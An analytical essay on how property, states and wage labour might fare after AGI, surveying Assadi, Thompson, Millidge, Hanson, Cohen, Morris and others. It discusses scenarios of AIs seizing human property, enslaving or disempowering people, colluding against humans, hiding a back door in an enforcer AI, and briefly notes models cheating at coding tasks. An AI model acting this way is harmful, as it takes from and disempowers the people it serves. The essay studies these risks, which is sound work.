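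This avoids treating every purchase as proof of a benefit. But the theory has no equations yet and doesn't predict what anyone would earn or own. Someone also has to choose the minimum levels and decide how much weight to give each part of a good life. Ruan wants the people affected to take part in those decisions, which requires institutions that are still accountable to them.

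## Whether private property and states would last

Many forecasts predict that the owners of capital will receive nearly all income, which can happen only if private property lasts. But people who argue about whether it would last often have different outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | What it means for someone with £50,000 in company shares | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Property abolished | The shares are worthless, because nobody recognises claims to companies | One AI controls everything, or things become so plentiful that nobody bothers with ownership |
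| Property kept, human shares dwindling | The shares keep paying, perhaps more each year, but people own less and less of the economy | AIs earn and save, and come to own most things |
| Property kept, present owners on top | The shares grow with the economy, and today's richest families own nearly everything | People keep control of the machines, as Trammell and Patel assume |

If AIs took everything people owned but still respected one another's claims, private property would survive, though humans would own none of it. Private property could instead be abolished peacefully. The essay in Stratechery predicts that our shared understanding of property would change considerably if AI made everything abundant.

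### A convention backed by force

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take all the non-federal property in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make this legal, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because owners everywhere else would fear losing their property next. People would then work and invest less, and there would be less for anyone to buy.

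Property is therefore partly a convention, like driving on the left, which people follow because they expect others to. But a thief can gain by breaking the convention, so property also depends on force.

A small model separates the two. A challenger wins a fight with probability *p* and gains *V*, or loses and suffers *C*. Either way it forfeits *D*, the value of future dealings with others who rely on the convention and no longer trust it. It attacks when:

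*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* > *D*

Suppose *V* is 2 and *C* is 4. If *D* is zero, the challenger attacks when its chance of winning is above 2/3. If *D* is 1, the chance has to be above 5/6, and if *D* is 2 or more, the challenger never attacks.

Police and armies protect owners by lowering *p* and raising *C*. If a superintelligence is certain to win, *p* is 1 and *C* no longer matters, so the owners' safety depends only on whether *V* exceeds *D*.

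Assadi's main evidence that *D* is large comes from Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But the civil war did much of this damage. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly every owner in the country, whereas AIs could take property from people and leave other AIs alone.

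### Why AIs might keep the convention

Assadi proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages, make contracts and own things, so that they would have something to lose if property rights collapsed. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal, arguing that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. According to Assadi, their solution assumes that AIs will want to hire people. His own is meant to work even if people live entirely off what they own.

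On the podcast, he imagined three types of AI, with A the least capable and C the most. Suppose the AIs take people's property because people are no longer useful. Type A can foresee that newer models will make it useless too and that it could then lose its savings the same way, so it has a reason to defend human property now. Type C may never become obsolete, but if it frightens the weaker AIs, they might refuse to work for it at the same wages.

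Filan objected that the strongest AIs could replace the strikers by seizing the weaker AIs' computers and running more copies of themselves there. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first, but agreed that nobody knows how easy this would be. Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which each AI that seized something from people would give the others less reason to hold back. If 200 AIs each had an independent 0.5% chance of seizing something, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Assadi suggested that AIs might police one another to prevent this.

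Filan's most awkward example was that people don't spare pigs in the hope that more capable beings will later spare people. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect anyone else's life or property, so there is no shared convention to protect, and that most people have never thought about what might succeed them. AIs certainly would have, which is a real difference, but nobody has yet seen a society in which the strong protect the weak only in the hope of being spared later themselves.

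The argument also holds only if AIs would need a convention. They would not need one if they could coordinate perfectly, but Assadi doubts that they could, because even rational parties hide information and struggle to bind their future selves. For example, if two AIs built a third to enforce a treaty, one of them could hide a back door in the enforcer.

A convention also wouldn't matter under a singleton, a world order in which one decision-maker at the top can prevent challenges to itself. Assadi accepts that property rights would help little if one AI quickly outgrew everyone else. He gives a 5–10% chance of an explosion in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing more chips. That is much lower than the chances Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo gave for an intelligence explosion before 2029, though they may have had a broader range of cases in mind. Assadi puts the risk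 of human extinction or enslavement at around 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### When a superintelligence would leave people something

Even without a convention, a thief may limit what it takes so that it can take more later. Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants people's zinc to make paperclips. If a government can punish theft, and loses less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If no government can punish theft but people can move their zinc production to a rival AI's territory, the first AI takes only part of the zinc so that they stay.

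If people can't leave either, the AI chooses between one large theft and a moderate tax every year. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything this year, *s* what it gets in each later year from people with little reason to produce, and *T* the yearly tax. Zinc next year is worth δ times as much to it as zinc now, where δ is between 0 and 1. It prefers the tax when:

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the AI taxes people as long as δ is at least 2/3. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a safety proposal to build AIs that care only about the short term, because a powerful one would have more reason to take everything at once.

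But the result depends on *s* being small. Thompson assumes that the AI wants people to keep producing, because its own computing power has better uses than making zinc. If it could cheaply build robots to run the mines, it might get 60 a year after seizing them, which is more than the tax of 40. It would then take everything, however patient it was. This argument weakens as machines become easier to copy, as does the argument that comparative advantage will protect jobs.

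Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could produce just enough to live on until the AI paid them in advance for more. Again, this works only if the AI wants something people make. For an AI that wants nothing from people but harms them by accident, such as through pollution, Thompson suggests paying it to stop. But it is hard to see what people could offer an AI that already supplies all its own needs.

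Where the model predicts restraint, people may still not own much in the usual sense, because the AI effectively owns what they produce and leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient AI would feed and educate its slaves and give them medical care if that increased what it could take from them.

### Rules that could last for millions of years

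Property could also last because no challenger ever had a realistic chance of winning. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make an extreme form of lock-in possible, meaning that an institution or set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. They have in mind at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument has four main steps:

1. AGI would make it possible to preserve whole minds, so an institution could ask them how its founding values apply to new situations.
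2. Error correction and spare copies could keep this information intact.
3. AIs could do all the institution's work, so it would not depend on human staff with different aims. It could also test the AIs for changes in their values.
4. If the institution once had unchallenged military and economic power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop rivals from emerging. The main remaining threats would be aliens and running out of usable resources.

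Finnveden gave a rough calculation for the second step. Suppose the institution keeps five copies of its files in different places, each with a 0.1% chance of destruction on any given day, and replaces lost copies within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day in a billion years is about 0.04%. This treats the losses as independent, but a war could destroy all the copies together.

The three authors claim only that lock-in is feasible, and the third step requires much better methods of controlling AI than anyone has now. Lock-in would also preserve whatever rules the institution started with, so a world government could protect shareholders or prevent the return of shares for a million years, depending on what it was founded to do.

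Storing a rule perfectly doesn't guarantee that later AIs will apply it as its founders intended. One reader pointed out that if all the AIs shared a flaw in their reasoning, a bad argument could convince them and they would never notice. Even without such a flaw, a rule that protects "the owner" becomes unclear once the owner has made ten copies of herself.

### Secure for some owners only

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to forecasts that treat human property rights as laws of physics. He compared relying on those rights to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. The comparison fits a singleton well because a singleton, like the sea, has no trading partners whose trust it could lose. It fits less well if many AIs trade with one another, since they would have a reason to keep some convention about property, though that convention could exclude humans.

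This has many precedents. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed England's monasteries, took their land and sold much of it. The new owners kept the land even during the reign of his Catholic daughter Mary. In the American South, courts protected slaveholders' property for generations, while enslaved people could legally own almost nothing.

Assadi answers that conquerors rarely take everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. He also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese they had conquered and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead. But these conquerors spared people who helped them govern or produced something they could tax, and people might do neither after full automation.

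Assadi thinks sharing a legal system with AIs would make people safer. He contrasts this with nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British settlers and Aboriginal people shared no property system, and the settlers took the whole island. But the Cherokee had adopted American farming methods and a similar system of government, signed treaties with the United States, and won a Supreme Court case in 1832. The United States still forced most of them off their land later that decade.

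Assadi thinks this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes had less reason to trust American offers and the later wars became more costly. In the model's terms, the United States incurred *D*. But white Americans kept trusting one another's property claims, including claims to what had been Cherokee land. Assadi also believes that Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy was economically rational, though not necessarily just. In his account, it would have pressed tribes to give up perhaps nine tenths of their land in exchange for ploughs and training. So even rational AIs might take most of what people own.

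Much depends on whether AIs would trust that the new convention would not later be used against them. Every AI that expects to become obsolete has a reason to object to a rule that takes property from the useless, but it may feel safe under a rule that takes property only from humans. Assadi replies that humans against AIs is only one of many ways to divide the world. If different kinds of AI develop inside human organisations, the natural alliances may include both humans and AIs. He adds that denying AIs any rights would make the division between humans and AIs more prominent.

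AIs with votes might not need to break any laws to take people's land. They could vote to tax land according to what it would earn as a data centre, and few people could afford the tax on their homes.

### Losing ground without losing anything

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people could start out owning all the capital, keep every legal right and still become minor owners. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy lost its dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence.

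Millidge's explanation is that the new wealth came from factories and railways, and most of it went to new firms that the landowners didn't own. Landowners could have invested in these firms, but the founders knew much more about the firms' value and often needed little outside money. Index fund investors have a similar problem today, since the funds hold established companies and miss most start-ups.

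Small losses in people's share of the economy compound. If AIs capture 1% of that share in each round of growth, it halves after 69 rounds. If they capture 10%, it halves in about seven. But if the economy also doubles in each round, after seven rounds at the 10% rate people own about 48% of an economy 128 times as large, which makes them about 61 times as rich as before. Millidge also expects living standards to rise for a long time while people's share and control decline.

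The comparison with landowners is imperfect because politics, as well as investment, contributed to their decline. In Britain, cheap American grain reduced farm rents from the 1870s, and Parliament later imposed heavy taxes on large estates when their owners died. Millidge's argument also assumes that AIs can keep what they earn. If the law gave an AI's earnings to its owner, the wealth that leaked away would go to other people, such as the founders of AI companies. Millidge therefore wants to prevent AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. Assadi expects AIs to own most property whatever we do, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings, but he thinks people could still keep what they have.

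People may be safer owning a small share of all wealth than a large one. Suppose AIs can act together and are certain to win. If people own 1% of all wealth, seizing it leaves the AIs better off only if the resulting disorder destroys less than 1% of the total. If people own 90%, seizing it leaves the AIs better off as long as the disorder destroys less than 90%. So AIs would be most tempted to attack if today's owners still owned nearly everything. Zvi Mowshowitz also expects trouble in such a world, because groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often lost their wealth.

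### What a government would still need from its citizens

The attack model also applies to a government considering cancelling an election. Its chance of success, *p*, depends on whether soldiers and police obey. During the Soviet hardliners' coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991, a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Automated forces would refuse such an order only if someone had built them to. The cost *D* includes the work, taxes and military service that angry citizens could withhold. If machines did the work and the fighting, a general strike would do the government very little harm.

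Thompson borrows much of his model from older theories about why rulers restrain themselves. A ruler who expects to stay in power takes only part of what his subjects produce, so that they keep producing. Rulers also compete for subjects who can move away, and sometimes accept limits on their power to encourage investment. All of this depends on the subjects being productive. A government whose revenue came from data centres would have these reasons to look after data centres. If it had been paying citizens a basic income, it might even save money when they left.

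Governments do look after some people they don't need. Democracies pay large pensions to retired people, who neither work nor fight, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. The second reason resembles Assadi's argument about AIs that fear becoming obsolete. But those governments still depend on the work of younger people, many of whom have retired parents. Norway gets a lot of its revenue from oil and is still a democracy, but it had been one for decades before it found the oil. So democratic institutions can survive when a government gains another source of income, but they would be much harder to rebuild afterwards if someone overthrew them.

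Territorial states also need things they can control within their borders. Data centres and power stations are large and hard to move, so a state can tax, inspect or seize them, but an AI could send a copy of itself abroad in seconds. Assadi expects many states with different mixtures of humans and AIs, and thinks wars and revolutions will continue.

If citizens lose their leverage, the instructions that developers give their AIs may matter more. A commenter on the LessWrong post *on owning galaxies* expects companies to keep training AIs to serve their users, obey national law and defer to a board, which would eventually include the government. Anyone trying to change these instructions secretly would have to get past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the authorities. The people in charge would be rich and have little reason to abolish money, and a revolution would be hard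 to organise during such rapid change. On this view, property and the state would last mainly because the people able to replace them would not want to.

Another commenter replied that whoever controlled the AIs would be a new ruling class, and could push shareholders aside as industrialists had pushed aside aristocrats. The first commenter answered that such a group would need help from existing leaders, perhaps including the largest shareholders, and so might keep money for the same reasons as today. A third doubted that AIs would reliably follow instructions, since current models sometimes cheat at programming tasks.

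Even an AI that always obeyed the law might not protect an election, because a government could change the law first. Developers could build AIs to refuse even then, as the soldiers in Moscow did, but then the AIs would be deciding which laws to obey.

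## Arguing from past changes in how people made a living

What rulers need from people depends on how those people make a living. A medieval king could live off villagers who couldn't read, but a government with railways and factories needed schools to train clerks and engineers. So one way to forecast society after AGI is to find earlier changes in production about as large as the one expected, see which institutions and values changed with them, and assume that the next change will follow the same pattern. Most writers who do this rely on two changes: the shift from foraging to farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, and the shift from muscle and firewood to fossil fuels, which began about 250 years ago.

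### Property that suits the tools

Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill goes with a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill with one of industrial capitalists. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen turned remarks like this into a careful argument. He separated the forces of production (tools, materials, skills and knowledge) from the relations of production, meaning who in practice controls those things and the people who work with them. In simplified form, the argument runs:

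1. People are fairly rational and inventive, and they face scarcity, so they tend to improve the forces of production over time.
2. Relations of production that once helped this improvement can later hold it back.
3. When that happens, people eventually replace them with relations that help.
4. Laws and governments then change to support the new relations.

Serfdom tied workers to a manor, which suited a lord with fields to plough, but a mill owner wanted workers who could move to the mill and whom he could dismiss when orders fell.

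Cohen matched types of society to the size of the surplus, which is what producers make beyond what they need to live. With no surplus, there are no classes. A small surplus supports lords or slaveholders, a moderately high one supports capitalism, and a massive one makes a classless society possible. Full automation would produce a massive surplus, so the theory seems to predict the end of classes, though Marx declined to describe the society that would follow.

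But Cohen also held that the class that wins a struggle over property is the one best able to develop production. Marx expected this to be the workers. After AGI, workers would no longer run anything, and the group best able to develop production might be AIs or whoever directs them. The same theory could therefore predict a classless society or a new ruling class.

The social theorist Jon Elster objected that Cohen explained property relations by their useful effects without showing what brings them about. Cohen replied that we can have good evidence for such an explanation before we know the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. The historical evidence is mixed. Revolutionaries first set up lasting socialist states in Russia and China, which were mostly agricultural, rather than in the industrial countries where Marx's theory led people to expect them. But Cohen later pointed out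 that the Soviet Union's failure fits the theory, which implies that socialism will fail where the forces of production are not yet advanced enough.

### Energy and values

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that the amount of energy people capture per person largely determines which values spread. He counts all captured energy, including food, fuel and animal feed.

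| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | About 5,000 kilocalories, rarely over 10,000 | About 10,000 to 30,000 | In the leading Western regions, 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000 |
| Political inequality | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Inequality of wealth | Bad | Good | Acceptable within limits |
| Inequality between men and women | Acceptable within limits | Good | Bad |
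| Violence | Often acceptable | Acceptable mainly when rulers use it | Bad |

Morris argues that some values help a society use its energy supply. Foragers move around and store little, so they gain little from obeying anyone. Farming societies that accepted kings and landlords could organise more labour, and they displaced those that did not. Industrial economies do better when anyone can take any job and most people can afford what the factories make, which favours more equality.

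In a reply printed in the same book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people hold from the values they ought to hold. Even if belief in kings helped farmers prosper, that would not make the belief correct.

Morris's theory is also hard to extend to life after AGI. Suppose energy capture rises tenfold, to 2.3 million kilocalories per person, but machines use nearly all the extra energy for work that involves no people. In Morris's theory, energy affects values through the work people have to do and how they organise it. If people no longer have to work, the theory suggests that modern egalitarian values would lose one of their supports, but it doesn't predict which values would replace them.

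### Three rates of growth

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper from around 2000, Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In one of the best fits, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Output thus grew about 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 144 times faster under industry than under farming. If a new mode of growth brought a similar speedup, output would double every nine to sixteen days.

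The result depends heavily on the doubling time used for industry. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, and at 3% annual growth it takes about 23. With a doubling time of fifteen years, which Hanson used in later writing, the same method gives the next mode a doubling time of three weeks to three months. Hanson said that the pattern only weakly suggests a new mode within a century. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that growth speeds up smoothly because more people have more ideas. If so, there are no separate modes to extrapolate from. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that estimates for most of this history are too unreliable to show much about the shape of the growth curve.

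Faster growth would strain institutions that run on a fixed timetable, though growth rates don't show who would own anything. At 3% annual growth, the economy is 16% larger at the end of a five-year parliament. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow that much in three days. Human voters and judges could not keep up, so either machines would make most decisions or people would have to limit the growth. Hanson described a society in much more detail for one possible next growth mode, an economy run by emulated human brains.

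### What a medieval villager could have predicted

We can try the method on a change that has already happened. Suppose an English villager in 1200 knows that foragers came before farmers. She notices that farmers are more numerous than foragers were, live in bigger settlements, practise more trades and obey more powerful rulers. By extending these trends, she correctly predicts huge cities, thousands of specialised jobs and governments that keep records on everyone.

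The same reasoning would lead her to predict more lords and more forced labour, but industrial countries abolished serfdom and slavery and gave most adults the vote. She would also expect more food to mean more children, as it had for thousands of years. Instead, birth rates fell as countries grew rich.

She could do better by asking conditional questions, such as how people would live if one family could grow enough food for fifty. Most people would have to live on something other than farming. Her village already hires extra hands at harvest, so she might guess that most of these people would work for wages. But she has no reason to expect the machines and fertilisers that would make this possible, and could not predict what most of the new jobs would be.

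A forager 12,000 years ago would find industrial society harder to predict because it lies two changes away. If he knew people who dried and stored salmon, he might infer that stored food gives people something to own, inherit and steal, but he would have little basis for predicting taxes, coins or wages. But if he assumed that people would always resent being ordered around, he would come closer to modern political values than the villager who extended a trend.

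### Few cases and many exceptions

With only two changes to study, it is easy to find trends by accident. If each feature of society had an even chance of rising or falling at each change, about half would move in the same direction both times. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which gives us a little more evidence. But people in the highlands of New Guinea farmed for thousands of years without forming states, so farming alone doesn't produce states.

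Production may not be the main cause either. *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019) examines a 2013 model of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE, in which military technology spreads, war intensifies, and societies develop institutions that hold large populations together. According to *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), monarchies tend to arise where military technology favours looters on horseback. A later analysis by Peter Turchin and colleagues found that both productive farming and new military technology, especially cavalry and iron weapons, helped predict the growth of large states. If weapons matter that much, a forecast based only on AI's effect on work leaves out one of the main causes.

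In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue against the idea that each way of making a living has its own kind of society. On the northwest coast of North America, foragers had hereditary nobles and kept large numbers of slaves. Many neighbouring foragers in California rejected slavery and admired thrift and hard work. Some peoples of the Great Plains gave a police force power over everyone during the bison hunt and took that power away when the season ended. In the Mexican city of Teotihuacan, people stopped building great pyramids around 300 CE and built comfortable apartment compounds for most of the population.

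A materialist could answer that northern fishers had more stored food worth raiding for. Graeber and Wengrow reply that many Californians also lived beside rivers full of fish, and argue that neighbouring peoples deliberately defined themselves against one another. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, also argues that early governments were diverse, and that later ones developed through innovation and frequent collapse rather than along a single path. *Cooperative Behavior in Pre-State Societies* (2025), a simulation based on the ancient African kingdom of Aksum, suggests that people can cooperate for a while without coercion, but that complex states probably need it.

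These exceptions count more against Cohen's theory than Morris's, because Morris describes averages and expects outliers. They also suggest that several different societies could exist with the same AI technology, at least for a time. How long they would coexist depends partly on competition. Medieval Europe had city-states and leagues of trading towns alongside territorial states. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) argues that territorial states had an advantage because they could standardise things like weights and measures and were better at waging war. They displaced their rivals in Europe, and this form of government then spread to the rest of the world, as Spruyt describes in *War, Trade, and State Formation*.

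### Whether competition would make states neglect people

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe generalised this argument in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). How a state is organised affects both its citizens' welfare and its ability to compete, so states organised in uncompetitive ways tend to lose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes their conclusion that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

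Suppose states can take a kind form, with a welfare of 8 and a strength of 6, or a harsh form, with a welfare of 4 and a strength of 5. The kind form wins because it is stronger. Then a new technology makes two more forms possible, one with a welfare of 10 and a strength of 6, and the other with a welfare of 3 and a strength of 9. People could now live better than ever, but any state that chose the kinder new form would lose to one that chose the harsher one. Every state therefore ends up with a welfare of 3, and none can safely change alone.

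The three researchers give ancient examples of technology both concentrating power and spreading it. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford the best weapons, and this elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm many ordinary men, and power became less concentrated.

Dafoe and MacInnes's argument requires strong competition, which may not always exist. Donnelly (2012), in *The Elements of the Structures of International Systems*, points out that simple forager bands had no government above them and still didn't fight wars or try to get ahead of one another. After hearing MacInnes present the work in July 2025, Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong". The premises do sound obvious, but how much competition it takes to make states treat people badly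 is much less obvious.

In *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, Levine and Modica use a related model to argue that conflict favours societies with the most free resources, meaning output left over after covering subsistence, incentives to work, transfers and whatever elites take. Suppose a state with educated, well-paid workers produces 100 and spends 70 on them, while a neglectful state produces 50 and spends 30. The first has 30 left over and the second has 20, so treating people well gives the first state an advantage. AGI could reverse this. After full automation, both might produce 1,000 without any workers. If the first still spent 300 on its citizens and the second spent nothing, they would have 700 and 1,000 left over. A ruling class's luxury consumption would also put a state at a disadvantage, because it uses up resources the state could spend on competing.

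At the same workshop, Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research group, used evolutionary game theory to respond to MacInnes. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell argued that equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare can exist under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

A repeated game shows how this could work. Each year, two states choose whether to look after their citizens or neglect them to gain an advantage. If both look after them, each scores 3. If both neglect them, each scores 1. If only one neglects them, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single year both states neglect their citizens, which gives MacInnes's result. But suppose each state looks after its citizens until the other stops, and then neglects them for ever. If a score next year is worth δ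 times as much as the same score now, a state has no reason to break the arrangement when:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

This holds whenever δ is at least ½. Having only two states helps because retaliation falls entirely on the state that broke the arrangement. With twenty, it would also hurt the eighteen that had done nothing wrong, and it might be hard to tell which state broke the arrangement first.

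The arrangement fails if one year of neglect gives a state enough of a lead to conquer the other, because then nobody is left to retaliate. If output doubled every few weeks, as in Hanson's extrapolation, even a brief lead could be decisive. But competition could also weaken. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, from two centuries of evidence, that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated among states. A world with one dominant state might therefore put less pressure on its government to sacrifice welfare, though its citizens would have nowhere else to go.

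### Which arrangements are old

All six present arrangements have ancient forms, but most of them became dominant or took their modern form recently.

| Arrangement | Early form | Modern form |
|---|---|---|
| Wage labour | Hired workers in Mesopotamia over 4,000 years ago | Most people's livelihood in industrial countries since the nineteenth century |
| Private ownership of productive property | Foragers' tools and fishing sites, then land sales in Mesopotamia over 4,000 years ago | Land that owners can freely sell, common for only a few centuries |
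| Money and markets | Exchange among foragers, then silver by weight and, around 600 BCE, coins | Markets that supply most daily needs, mainly since industrialisation |
| Firms | Assyrian merchants' partnerships, nearly 4,000 years ago | Lasting companies with tradable shares since the seventeenth century |
| Territorial states | Kingdoms and city-states from about 3300 BCE | States with exclusive borders, dominant in Europe since about the seventeenth century and worldwide since the twentieth |
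| The separate human person | Personal belongings and inheritance, often under the control of a family head | Equal legal rights for nearly all adults, mostly since the nineteenth century |

Property, trade and states survived the change from farming to industry, which is some evidence that they can adapt. Mass wage labour and the large company developed with industry and have not been through a comparable change. But an institution's age doesn't guarantee that it will survive. Slavery was at least as old as writing, and nearly every country had abolished it within two centuries of the first steam-powered factories.

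## Arguing from competition and selection

If some people, firms or machines grow faster than the rest and pass on whatever makes them grow, they will eventually make up most of the population unless something stops them. A forecaster can make this selection argument without knowing which inventions come first or who is in charge at the start. Unlike historical comparison, it doesn't require an earlier change that resembles the arrival of AGI, which may not exist.

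Suppose one group owns 1% of the world's resources and increases its holdings by 6% a year, while everyone else manages 5%. The group catches up with everyone else after *t* years, where:

(1.06/1.05)^*t* = 99

A group that starts with 1% of the resources would catch up with everyone else in about 485 years and own 99% after another 485. Its starting size matters surprisingly little. If it started with a millionth of the resources, ten thousand times less, catching up would take about three times as long, or 1,460 years. The pace of growth matters much more. If the same percentages applied per month instead of per year, the 1% group would catch up in about 40 years. If everyone else's holdings doubled every 30 days and the group's doubled every 25, it would take less than three years.

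In the first example, everyone else is about 19 billion times richer by the time the group catches up. But no economy confined to the Earth could grow that much, so the two sides would eventually compete for land or energy, and one side's gain would be the other's loss. The gap in growth rates also has to last for centuries. If rivals copy the faster group's habits, those habits spread worldwide without the group itself taking over.

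People can easily credit selection with outcomes that had other causes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud gives the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex, as an extreme example of an uncompetitive culture. But only an elite among the Cathars gave up sex, and the sect disappeared after a crusade and decades of persecution.

### An economy of copied people

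In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applies this kind of reasoning to a whole society. He assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. The model, which he calls an em (short for emulation), has the habits and personality of the person scanned. Its owner can copy it and run it at different speeds, but nobody understands brains well enough to redesign it beyond a few tweaks. Hanson also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive.

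That last assumption has aged badly, since other kinds of AI have advanced very quickly and nobody has emulated a human brain. But much of the book's reasoning requires only that workers are cheap to copy:

1. If firms can copy a trained worker, they keep making copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run.
2. Wages therefore fall until they barely cover the cost of the computer and a share of the training.
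3. Employers copy the most productive workers, so copies of about a thousand people earn most of the wages.
4. Factories can now make workers as fast as they make machines, so the economy doubles every few weeks.

Suppose a year of computing for an em accountant costs £1,000, and training her costs £500,000. If her firm makes 10,000 copies, each copy's share of the training cost is £50, so the wage falls to about £1,050 a year, too little for a human accountant to live on. In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson adds that employers would also have to pay enough extra to get at least two productive ems to compete for each type of job. He accepts that minimum wage laws could keep pay higher, but by the logic of selection, a city without such laws would grow faster.

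An em earning subsistence wages might work twelve hours a day, but it would not suffer hunger or pain, and it would spend its leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. All the copies of one person would form a clan, known by a single name such as John. Clan members would trust one another more than identical twins do, so the clan would borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain over pay on their behalf.

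Running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much. Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times faster than a human, with managers faster still, and expects speed to become a mark of status. From a rough extrapolation of earlier eras, he estimates that the em era will last only a year or two. At a typical em's speed, that is one or two thousand subjective years, far longer than the few centuries an em could work before its mind became too inflexible to compete.

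Wages make up a growing share of income in Hanson's world of ems, whereas Trammell and Patel expect the labour share to fall towards zero. The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Hanson counts ems as workers and humans earn no wages in either case.

Hanson has several reasons for trusting standard social science here. Ems are copies of people, so findings about people under pressure should apply to them. Fierce competition should bring their behaviour closer to economists' models, which usually assume such competition. He also thinks earlier forecasters foresaw, at least dimly, how disruptive technologies would change society. But he chose some assumptions, such as lightly regulated markets, partly because they are simple to analyse. Each further detail about cities, law or religion could also be wrong, so the complete picture is much less likely to be right than the prediction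 about wages.

### What copying does to the six arrangements

| Arrangement | In *The Age of Em* |
|---|---|
| Wage labour | Kept, with pay close to the cost of running an em |
| Private ownership of productive property | Kept, and humans live on what they own |
| Money and markets | Kept and extended, perhaps to the sale of votes and citizenship |
| Firms | Kept, but larger, often with whole teams of copied workers |
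| Territorial states | A few large city-states, perhaps with votes weighted by speed |
| The separate human person | Kept for humans, but among ems the clan takes over many of its functions |

Short-lived copies do most of the work in Hanson's scenario. An em might make a copy that spends an hour on one task and then ends. Hanson expects ems to regard this as forgetting an hour rather than dying. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes his description of deleting a copy a few hours old as "a rather small loss", and responds, "Really?" Selection would favour ems that agreed with Hanson, because an em that refused to make such copies would lose work to one that didn't mind. Their agreement would explain how the economy keeps running, but it would not settle whether the copies lose something important.

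The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), used a selection argument to attack Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*. He objected that Hanson often infers what ems would do from what people usually do, though only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people would become ems. Caplan expects employers to choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with almost no personal life, which would make most of the book's details nearly the opposite of the truth. In a second Econlib post (2016), he called it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religion.

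Hanson takes selection into account. He expects ems to be religious and married because productive people today tend to be. This is a good inference only if faith and marriage make people productive, rather than merely being correlated with productivity. An employer who could test thousands of slightly different copies would soon find out whether they do.

Caplan also complained that only about 2% of the book concerns biological humans, who would be extremely rich. In another post for Econlib, he summarised the view he and Hanson largely share, that people will continue to live well above subsistence, vastly outnumbered by machines that earn only enough to keep running. This requires people to keep their property. Hanson thinks they might, because we rarely kill or rob retired people today.

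A more basic problem is that copying could remove the reasons for having separate firms and states. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026) illustrates this with ancient Egypt. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer the world had to send a general, who might prefer to be pharaoh himself, and appoint officials, who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Two AIs might also merge instead of trading, leaving no buyer or seller and no need for a price.

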